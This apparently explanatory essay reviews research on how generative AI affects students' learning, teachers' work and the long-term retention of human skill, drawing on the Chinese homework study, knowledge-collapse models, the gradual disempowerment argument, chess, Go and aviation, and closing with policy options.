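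These students may still have lost something. Non-users who spent longer on homework did better on exams, and after six months no AI user spent more than 65 minutes. A student who used to spend 70 minutes and now spends 55 may match non-users who always spent 55, but do worse than before. The researchers describe the losses in this group as small, not zero. The comparison also doesn't show that schools could prevent losses by requiring an hour of homework. The students who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI, and a student who only wants to fill the hour can leave the page open without working.

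### Is the loss really that large?

The 20% drop in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would take an average student to about the 8th percentile. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, by Gabriel Demombynes, calls this extraordinarily large for education research. The figure is so large partly because each student's score is an average over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less from student to student than scores in a single subject, so the same drop amounts to more standard deviations. In math alone, scores fell 22%, or 0.84 SD.

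Strömberg and colleagues note that the 20% loss they found is close to the 17% loss among Turkish students who practiced with a plain chatbot. But in standard deviations, the Turkish loss was only 0.19, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in math.

Something other than AI could also have lowered students' scores just as they started using it. Demombynes gives the example of parents who move away for work. Their children might turn to AI for help and do worse at school for reasons unrelated to AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students in their data ever had a drop of more than 20% over six months without using AI. If troubles at home were the explanation, they should have caused many such drops in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used AI. This is a good argument against such troubles explaining the whole loss, but they could still explain some of it.

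The dates are more puzzling. The researchers estimated some of their largest losses, around 25%, in early 2023, among students who said they had started using generative AI five months earlier. That was before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and Doubao in August 2023, so it is hard to see which AI tool these students could have used for their homework. If they had misremembered and started later, their scores should have fallen less by early 2023. Few students said they had started so early, so this doesn't overturn the main result, but it suggests that something besides AI lowered their scores or that there is a problem with the data.

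The study is fairly good evidence that having AI do homework harms learning, especially since the Turkish trial found the same in a randomized comparison. The size of the loss will remain much less certain until researchers repeat the study elsewhere, preferably with records of when students used AI.

### Problems that are easy to paste

Rismanchian and colleagues compared text and graph problems using 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an adaptive math platform, rather than students' memories. They found that students fell behind in supervised tests on the text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot. According to Fan, their performance in unsupervised work rose.

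This comparison is between kinds of problem rather than students. A student whose parents had moved away would probably do worse on both kinds, so trouble at home is unlikely to explain the gap. But some other change that affected only text problems could explain it. The comparison also can't show how much a typical AI user lost, because it doesn't identify who used AI.

University grades show a similar split. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed more than 500,000 grades. In courses with a lot of writing or programming, the share of top grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT came out. The rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework, with no comparable gain on supervised exams.

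Homework has therefore become a poor way to tell whether students are learning. Among the Chinese AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores did worse on exams. Teachers had little reason to suspect a general problem, because each usually taught only one subject, and a student's score in one subject can fall by 20% for many reasons. The estimated fall in the county's average exam score was only 3.4% over the first two school years. It reached 9.9% in June 2025, after many more students had started using AI.

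### When teachers use AI

AI can also affect students who never use it, if their teachers use it to prepare lessons. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, tested this in a chain of private schools in Turkey. They gave randomly chosen teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant customized to the national curriculum. The ten-week trial included 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, according to Barshay's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026). Teachers mostly used the assistant to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

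Their students found the classes less enjoyable, less interesting and less important than students in the control group did. Motivation fell by 0.11 SD, a small effect. Average scores on externally run exams didn't change, but scores fell among students of lower-performing teachers, who also became less confident.

Alp Sungu suspects that good teachers revise what the AI writes, while weaker ones use it unchanged. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't watch any lessons or examine the materials. They classified teachers as lower-performing if their students had lower marks before the trial, so these teachers may have been no worse than the others. Their students may just depend more on having lessons that suit them. Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the trial can't show what would happen if teachers used no AI.

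Sungu and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on another's behalf but has different incentives. Here, the teacher saves an evening of preparation but the students get a duller lesson.

AI seems to help teachers more with narrower tasks. Walker and colleagues report that educators who got AI drafts or suggestions gave students more and better feedback without spending more time on it. In earlier research, suggestions during a session especially helped tutors with less experience or lower ratings, the opposite of what happened with weaker teachers in Turkey. This may be because tutors still have to do the teaching when AI suggests how to respond to a particular mistake, whereas teachers can hand out a finished worksheet without thinking about who will use it.

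### Programs with a teacher in charge

AI has raised scores in some programs where teachers decided how students used it, including the eight-week trial in Sierra Leone and a World Bank program in Nigeria. In the Nigerian program, teachers guided students as they practiced English with a chatbot after school. It raised scores by 0.31 SD, but the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain probably came from additional time with a teacher.

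Demombynes points out that the Nigerian gain is less than a quarter of the loss in China. The comparison is a little unfair because the Chinese figure of 1.4 SD is an average over many subjects. The loss in a single subject was typically about half as large, though still more than double the Nigerian gain. He worries that the effects of students' own AI use could outweigh what carefully designed programs achieve. A program reaches students for a few hours a week, while a chatbot on a phone is available every evening.

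These programs were also much smaller than a national school system, and reserving class time is not enough to reproduce them. In trials of an AI reading tutor by Robinson and colleagues, nearly half of the elementary students who were supposed to use it on their own never did, even though their schools had set aside time for it. Several American states have started or are preparing AI tutoring pilots, according to K-12 Dive. But Susanna Loeb, who runs a tutoring research center at Stanford, says in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that there is no solid evidence that AI tutoring works at scale in the United States.

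### Who gains and who loses

In China, the students who used AI most had the largest losses in monthly exam scores. The estimated loss was about 5% for those who used it for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who used it for five hours or more. Boys lost slightly more than girls, mainly because they used AI more. Students in grades 7 to 9 lost 24%, compared with 17% for those in grades 10 to 12. Teachers said the older students did more of their work under supervision.

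The top third of students lost 24% and the bottom third lost 16%, so AI narrowed the gap, but only by harming the top students more. The difference is partly due to the researchers measuring both losses as a percentage of the overall average score. If scores followed a bell curve and the overall average were 100, the top third would average about 116 and the bottom third about 84. Losses of 24 and 16 points would then be similar shares of each group's own average, at 21% and 19%.

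In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained the most from AI lessons. This is compatible with the Chinese result. Students who already know more can learn more from a good lesson. They may also learn more from homework, and so lose more if they stop doing it.

At Maryland, the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents hadn't gone to college as among other students. The difference would be worrying if the assistant had caused it, but the main result is too doubtful to conclude much about one group. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI widens or narrows inequality in education.

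### The stock-formation gap

AI companies have far more data on how people use AI than any school does, but their data can't show whether people are learning. Fan calls this the *stock-formation gap*, where "stock" is the skills people already have and "formation" is building new ones.

Suppose a statistician and a first-year student both ask a chatbot to write code for the same analysis. The statistician could have written it and wants to save ten minutes, while the student couldn't have and was supposed to be learning how. The chatbot company's records would show two identical requests and two satisfied users. To find out whether the student learned anything, someone would have to test her later without the chatbot.

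The largest trials that Fan reviews have only about a thousand participants, while analyses of chatbot use cover millions of conversations. In one analysis of more than four million conversations, people worked together with the AI in 57% and handed tasks over to it in 43%. These figures show how mostly skilled workers divided work with the AI, but they provide little evidence of how people become skilled.

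Fan says nobody has the data to tell whether AI is eroding skills across society. He proposes linking people's chat records, with their consent, to later tests without AI. Researchers would also randomly vary whether the assistant gives people answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts. The Chinese study does part of this on a large scale by linking students' use of AI to their closed-book exams. But the researchers had no chat records, so they had to infer from the time spent on homework which students were handing it over to AI.

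The gap matters because when technology has replaced workers, societies have usually recovered by teaching the next generation the skills that new jobs require. If AI also weakens learning, that recovery could be slower, and the problem wouldn't appear in productivity data until the people who had learned without AI retired.

### What governments and schools are choosing

Estonia is introducing AI nationwide while studying its effects. Its AI Leap program began giving high school students and teachers access to AI in 2025. OpenAI has developed measurement tools with the University of Tartu and Stanford. In March 2026, it said researchers were studying the tools with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months.

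The tools automatically find moments in conversations when students might be learning, grade how well the AI taught them, and track whether each student becomes more persistent or better at planning their studies. ChatGPT also gives students standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking. Schools can add any exam scores they have.

The exam scores are the most important part. A student can have an excellent conversation about fractions and still be unable to add two of them the next day, so grading conversations doesn't close the gap Fan describes. Tests that students take inside ChatGPT could help, but only if students have no other AI available while they take them. Estonia would need a comparison group, because if every school gets AI at about the same time, its effects will be hard to separate from those of other changes. Since OpenAI sells the product it is helping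 to evaluate, independent researchers should be able to analyze the data and publish whatever they find.

Other school systems have restricted AI. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. There is some evidence for more caution with younger students, who lost more in the Chinese study, though that study didn't include elementary schools. A ban also protects class time for working without AI.

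But a ban in school can't stop students from using AI for homework, which is where the Chinese losses seem to have come from. Strömberg and colleagues suggest telling students how much they could lose by handing their homework to AI, giving more weight to in-person exams without AI, and having parents and teachers pay more attention to students' effort than to their homework scores. Schools could do all of this with or without a ban. Giving exams more weight would probably help most, because it would give students a reason to do their homework themselves. It would also put more pressure on students who do badly in exams, so frequent short tests in class may be better than one large exam at the end of the year.

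New York and Los Angeles could also test whether their restrictions work by comparing their results on supervised state tests with those of similar districts that allow AI. They could survey students in both groups about how much they use AI at home. If students in the restricted districts use it just as much for homework, their test scores will show little about how children learn without it.

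## Whether the approach can extend to a whole civilization

Schools that test students without AI assume that they will need what they learned. This becomes harder to assume as AI improves. If AI outperforms people at most tasks, employers will have little reason to pay for human skill, and someone who can't add fractions may never suffer for it. A civilization might still want people who can check what its AI systems do, decide what to use them for, and manage without them if they fail. It could try to keep people capable the way a good tutor does, but tutors depend on conditions that such a society may not provide.

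### What a classroom provides

A teacher who helps a class learn fractions relies on several things she didn't have to arrange. The curriculum specifies which skill to teach. She can add fractions herself, so she can judge how each student is doing. Her help ends no later than the exam. She and the students' parents can keep them working when they would rather stop. And students who can do fractions without help get benefits such as a better grade or an easier time with algebra.

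| What scaffolding relies on | If AI outperforms people at most tasks |
|---|---|
| A known skill to aim at | Weaker: jobs no longer determine what to learn, so people have to choose |
| A helper who can judge progress | Survives for most skills |
| A point where help ends | Fails unless someone creates one |
| A third party who keeps the learner at it | Doubtful: employers and governments may lose their reasons to insist |
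| A world that rewards doing the task unaided | Fails for most paid work |

No such society exists yet, so these are predictions rather than findings.

Choosing which skills to build would be difficult but possible. Schools already teach music and history to many students who will never use them at work. Judging progress might get easier, since chess programs can already rate every move the best human players make. Progress would be harder to judge in skills with no agreed right answer. An AI could assess whether citizens understand a government budget, but people could not check its assessment if none of them could follow the budget without AI.

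Human help usually ends because the helper gets tired, costs money or has other people to help. A parent stops tying a child's shoelaces partly because it is a nuisance. An AI assistant has none of these limits, so its help ends only if someone decides it should.

The missing reward is the most serious problem. Pea suggested weighing the risk of losing a tool against the effort of learning to manage without it. Reliable AI makes that risk small for any one person, and in an emergency they could probably find someone else with the skill. But if everyone reasons this way, eventually nobody will have the skill.

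### When good advice stops people from learning

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of a similar problem. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how stocks and bonds work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as how much risk they can afford. The argument goes like this:

1. A good decision takes both kinds of knowledge. Knowing your own situation is useless if you know nothing about investing.
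2. People who study investing learn about both. They do it for their own benefit, but they also add a little to what the community knows, for instance by answering a question online.
3. AI gives people accurate advice about their own situation, so they gain less from studying and do less of it.
4. The community's general knowledge then grows more slowly, while some of it keeps going out of date.
5. With less general knowledge to build on, studying becomes even less worthwhile for the next generation.

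The model measures general knowledge by its precision, a number that is higher when the community is less uncertain. From one generation to the next, it changes like this:

new stock = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (old stock + what people add) + how much the world changes)

Suppose the stock of knowledge is 2, each generation adds 2, and the world changes by 0.25. The new stock is 1 ÷ (1/4 + 0.25) = 2, so knowledge holds steady. If AI halves what people add, the stock falls to 1.71 in the next generation and eventually settles at 1.56. Knowledge would disappear only if people responded to the smaller stock by studying still less.

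The outcome depends mainly on how strongly people respond to the reward for studying, which economists measure with an *elasticity*. If the reward halves, people with an elasticity of 1 study half as much, and people with an elasticity of 4 study a sixteenth as much. In the basic model, knowledge can collapse to zero only if the elasticity is above 4. Above 4, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it, and if AI advice is accurate enough, every community does. Below 4, some knowledge survives at any given level of accuracy, but more accurate AI leaves less of it.

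Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical" and don't estimate the elasticity. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, identifies the elasticity as the model's most important unmeasured number. A value above 4 seems high for most adults, so gradual erosion is more plausible than total collapse, although the Chinese students who stopped doing their own homework show that some people respond very strongly.

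The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AI can already make discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics. When Acemoglu and colleagues added such discoveries to the model, general knowledge no longer fell to zero, but more accurate AI advice still reduced it. That result assumes a fixed rate of AI discovery. If AI that gives better advice also discovers much more, general knowledge could grow even as people contribute less. People might then make excellent decisions with AI while becoming less able to make them alone, which the model doesn't measure.

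Robbins raises another objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. The model's generations are identical and never overlap, and Robbins argues that including older people would change its results about when knowledge is stable.

There is some evidence that people are sharing less knowledge in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. But programmers who ask a chatbot instead may learn just as much without leaving a public record, so the decline is only weak evidence that they know less.

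### Should governments make AI advice worse?

In the model, moderately accurate AI leaves people better off and very accurate AI leaves them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a rule that deliberately adds errors to AI advice. If knowledge has already fallen too far, a government would first suspend AI advice until people had rebuilt their knowledge, then permit advice up to a fixed accuracy.

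Capping AI accuracy would be risky even if the model were right. In a very large community that shares knowledge well, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the level that causes collapse, where α measures how quickly studying becomes harder as people do more of it. An elasticity above 4 means α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A government that overestimated that level by 25% could set a cap high enough to cause the collapse it was trying to prevent. Patients and investors would also have to accept worse advice than their AI could give.

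A safer recommendation from the model is to help people share what they learn. In the model, better sharing always improves welfare and makes collapse less likely. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples.

The basic model also includes only AI that replaces effort. It has no tutor that helps people learn more from each hour of study, so it can't show whether changing the kind of help would work better than making the advice less accurate.

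### When AI does the apprentice's work

AI could also make apprenticeships less common. Much of what an expert knows is hard to write down, and a novice learns it by working alongside the expert. Novices usually can't afford to pay for this training, so they do simple work in exchange. If AI does that work more cheaply, the expert has less reason to take on a novice.

Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo (2025) study how AI affects the bargain between one expert and one novice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a whole economy in which novices compete for the best experts. Ide assumes that each novice works for one expert, learns everything that expert knows, and becomes an expert in the next period. In the model, the most skilled experts each pass their methods to several novices, and this spread of good methods makes the economy grow.

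Suppose a leading architect runs one project at a time with four junior architects. AI then takes over half of the routine work, so the project needs only two. The other two find jobs with less skilled architects, who previously couldn't afford to hire them. Total output rises at once, because AI does the routine work faster and more architects are in business. But two of the juniors now learn from worse mentors and later become worse mentors themselves. In Ide's model this can slow growth for generations, even if every junior still has a job.

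The effect reverses if AI saves the leading architect enough time. If she can run three projects instead of one, with two juniors on each, six people learn from her instead of four.

Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better. Several studies have found weaker employment among junior workers in jobs more exposed to AI, and news reports suggest that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. But the argument depends on whether AI has changed who learns from whom, and Ide acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on this.

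In the model, the harm occurs because juniors can't borrow to pay for training, since a bank can't repossess a skill the way it can a house. If that is right, a government could help by subsidizing training places with leading experts, without restricting AI.

The subsidy makes sense only while the economy needs human experts. Ide's argument is about AI that replaces beginners and makes experts more productive. Once AI outperforms the experts too, the economy could grow without their skills, and nobody would have a financial reason to pass them on.

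### Why institutions might stop trying

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people. States wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI does the work and taxes on AI profits pay for the state, that reason weakens.

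Competition makes it hard for any one institution to keep relying on human skill, because a company that insists on training people and having them oversee its AI may lose business to one that doesn't. People may also give up on skills before AI has mastered them, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". For example, medical students who expect AI to read X-rays may avoid radiology. Hospitals then run short of radiologists and have to adopt AI sooner, which seems to confirm the students' prediction.

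A government could step in, but the companies that profit from AI would have more money to spend on influencing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's losses of economic, political and cultural influence would reinforce one another in this way until they could no longer be reversed. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

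This too is an argument, supported by history but not tested. It explains well why a company acting alone might stop investing in people, but is less convincing on why voters would let this go on until they had lost the power to stop it. Parents want their children to be capable for more than economic reasons, and a rich society could afford to educate everyone even if it didn't need the workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. AI has kept improving since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so the political assumptions seem more open to doubt than the technical one.

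If the argument is right, it is a serious problem for skill-building AI, because even a superb tutor available to everyone would change little if people had no reason to use it and institutions had no reason to encourage them to.

### Chess after Deep Blue

For decades, chess players have lived with computers that play better than they do. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. By the early 2000s, leading players said they couldn't beat the best programs running on an ordinary computer.

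*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared more than 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players with the moves that strong programs recommended, and found that the quality of play mostly improved steadily over four decades. The youngest top players improved especially fast in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet became widely available. The researchers found no significant effect yet from newer programs based on neural networks, although their introduction describes a marked improvement from these too.

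Steady improvement could have happened without computers. Bilalić and colleagues cite a better comparison from the 1980s. Players in West Germany had consistent access to chess computers, and they improved more than players in the Soviet Union, who lacked it. The two countries differed in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tested whether grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess. All of them solved more puzzles after studying its ideas than before. Some of the later puzzles may have been easier, though, since the researchers couldn't make them all equally hard.

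People also kept playing chess. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) gives the website's own count, which may include many people who rarely play. Spectators want to see what people can do, and an opponent of similar ability is more fun than one who always wins. Unaided skill is therefore still valued in chess, but hardly any other work is like this. A patient who needs an operation wants it to succeed and may not care whether a person or a machine performs it.

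Chess tournament rules also help, because they ban computer help during games, so players know when their help will end. Players can still memorize a program's moves beforehand. According to TechSpot, Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player, has promoted a form of chess with random starting positions, which makes most of that memorization useless.

### Go players who could see the AI's reasoning

Go provides better evidence about what people learn from a superior AI. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Players could study AlphaGo's moves but not its reasons for them. A free program called Leela Zero came out in October 2017. It and later tools showed players how likely each move was to lead to a win and how the AI would respond to alternatives.

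Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. They used Leela Zero to calculate how much worse each move was than the AI's choice:

gap = chance of winning after the AI's move − chance of winning after the player's move

If the AI's move would leave a Go player with a 52% chance of winning and the player's own move leaves 49%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points. It hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory but shrank markedly after Leela Zero came out. Professionals who couldn't use the programs because they were doing military service did not improve.

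Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning what they could not learn from its moves alone. This is plausible, but the two periods differed in other ways. With Leela Zero, players could analyze their own games and get feedback on every move, and they had longer to practice. The players in the military presumably also had less time for Go, so lack of access to AI may not be the only reason they didn't improve.

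The gain was also narrow. It appeared in the first 50 moves, while play from about move 51 to 140 didn't noticeably improve. Positions recur most often early in a game, so players may have memorized some of the AI's favorite openings. And because Leela Zero was the judge, a player who copied its style would score better even without playing any better. (Winners did have smaller gaps than losers, so the measure isn't just about style.)

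Go also shows that when nobody enforces the end of AI help, a player may keep using it. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used an AI program during an online match in a tournament with $175,000 in prizes, and later confessed. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her other matches.

### Pilots who still have to fly by hand

Airline pilots keep up their manual flying skills even though they seldom use them. *Manual Flight Operations*, from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. Fatal accidents have become rarer as cockpits have become more automated, so nobody wants to return to less automation. But pilots still have to take over when the automation fails.

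The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airlines to train pilots in flying by hand. It also issues advice that has no legal force. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) says that every pilot in the crew is responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the plane manually, and that airlines should identify suitable times to practice this on normal flights. A safety alert from the FAA (2022) asks airlines to include its recommendations in their policies, training and pilot skill checks.

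Pilots need cognitive skills, such as navigating and recognizing failures, as well as skill at handling the controls. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, cites a NASA study which concluded that these cognitive skills erode quickly without practice. A pilot who can land smoothly by hand may still be slow to notice that an instrument is wrong.

Aviation shows that an industry can pay for practice its customers never see, but it provides much less evidence that the practice works. The FAA's advice doesn't compare pilots at airlines that followed it with pilots at airlines that didn't.

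Manual flying practice also has a clear purpose, since regulators have seen from accidents what can happen when pilots manage a plane's flight path badly. If automated systems someday handle emergencies more safely than pilots do, this reason for practice will disappear. Chess would survive such a change because people enjoy it, but flying an airliner by hand would probably survive only as a hobby.

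### Who would have to act

People who want to keep a society capable have several levers, and each asks something different of a different group.

| Lever | Who has to act | What it costs them | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings that guide before answering | AI developers, schools, and companies that build on AI models | Little to build, but some users will be annoyed or leave | Trials show that hints and teachers' notes can prevent harm to students |
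| Training AI for users' long-term ability | AI developers | Slow studies of real users, and perhaps lost customers | Mostly argument, plus tests with simulated students |
| Protected practice | Employers and schools, or regulators who require it | Paid time, and slower or worse work | Long use in aviation, but no trial showing that it preserves skill |
| Exams and licences without AI | Governments, professional bodies and schools | Supervision, and fewer people who qualify | Chess and Go contests, plus economic theory |

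Changing a chatbot's default settings is the easiest way to extend the approach to many people. Fan points out that the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial used the same model as the plain chatbot, with different instructions, so any company or school that offers a chatbot could do something similar. But people can switch off a default, so defaults mainly help those who already want to learn.

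Liu and colleagues want developers to build AI that works toward people's long-term ability. They compare it to a mentor who notices that a student keeps coming back for solutions and stops to talk about why practice matters. Their experiments used only an ordinary assistant, so they don't show whether an AI trained this way would do better.

To train such an AI, a developer would need to measure how well people perform without it weeks after using it, which takes far longer than finding out whether they liked a reply. The developer would also bear the whole cost, and could lose users to rivals that kept offering instant answers. It might start with users who have said they want to learn, since they are the least likely to leave.

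Protected practice, in which people work without AI to build or maintain their skills, can do more harm as AI improves. Suppose a clinic does 10,000 colonoscopies a year, and doctors find a growth in 30% of patients with AI and 27% without it. If doctors do a tenth of the examinations unaided, they will miss growths in about 30 patients whom AI would have helped them catch. If better AI raises the detection rate with AI to 35%, they will miss growths in about 80 such patients. Having the AI check each recording afterwards would avoid most of this harm, and so would practicing on simulators.

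Exams and licences address more of the missing conditions than the other levers do. They specify a skill, set a date when help ends, and reward people who can manage without it. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, required training keeps people from cutting their effort so sharply, which is a reason to expect exams and licences to work. The Stone Center concludes that in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it. Repeated checks, like those for pilots, would guard against deskilling better than a single exam at the start of a career.

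But a licence motivates people only if they need it. If the law lets AI prepare company accounts without an accountant, few people will study for years to become one. A government would have to reserve some work for people, or pay them to keep the skills to do it. Reserving work could mean giving up a better or cheaper service, so it would be hard to justify for most jobs. It would be easiest to justify for a few roles in which people check AI systems or take over from them, such as auditing the systems that run a power grid.

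A government can also solve part of the competition problem. If it requires every airline to give its pilots the same practice, none can gain an advantage by skipping it. This doesn't help when countries compete, because a country that spends money on human skill could fall behind one that spends it on AI. But keeping a few thousand auditors and engineers in practice would cost a large country very little, so it could do this without waiting for an agreement with other countries. Keeping the whole population capable would cost far more and would probably depend on people valuing their own abilities enough to vote for it.
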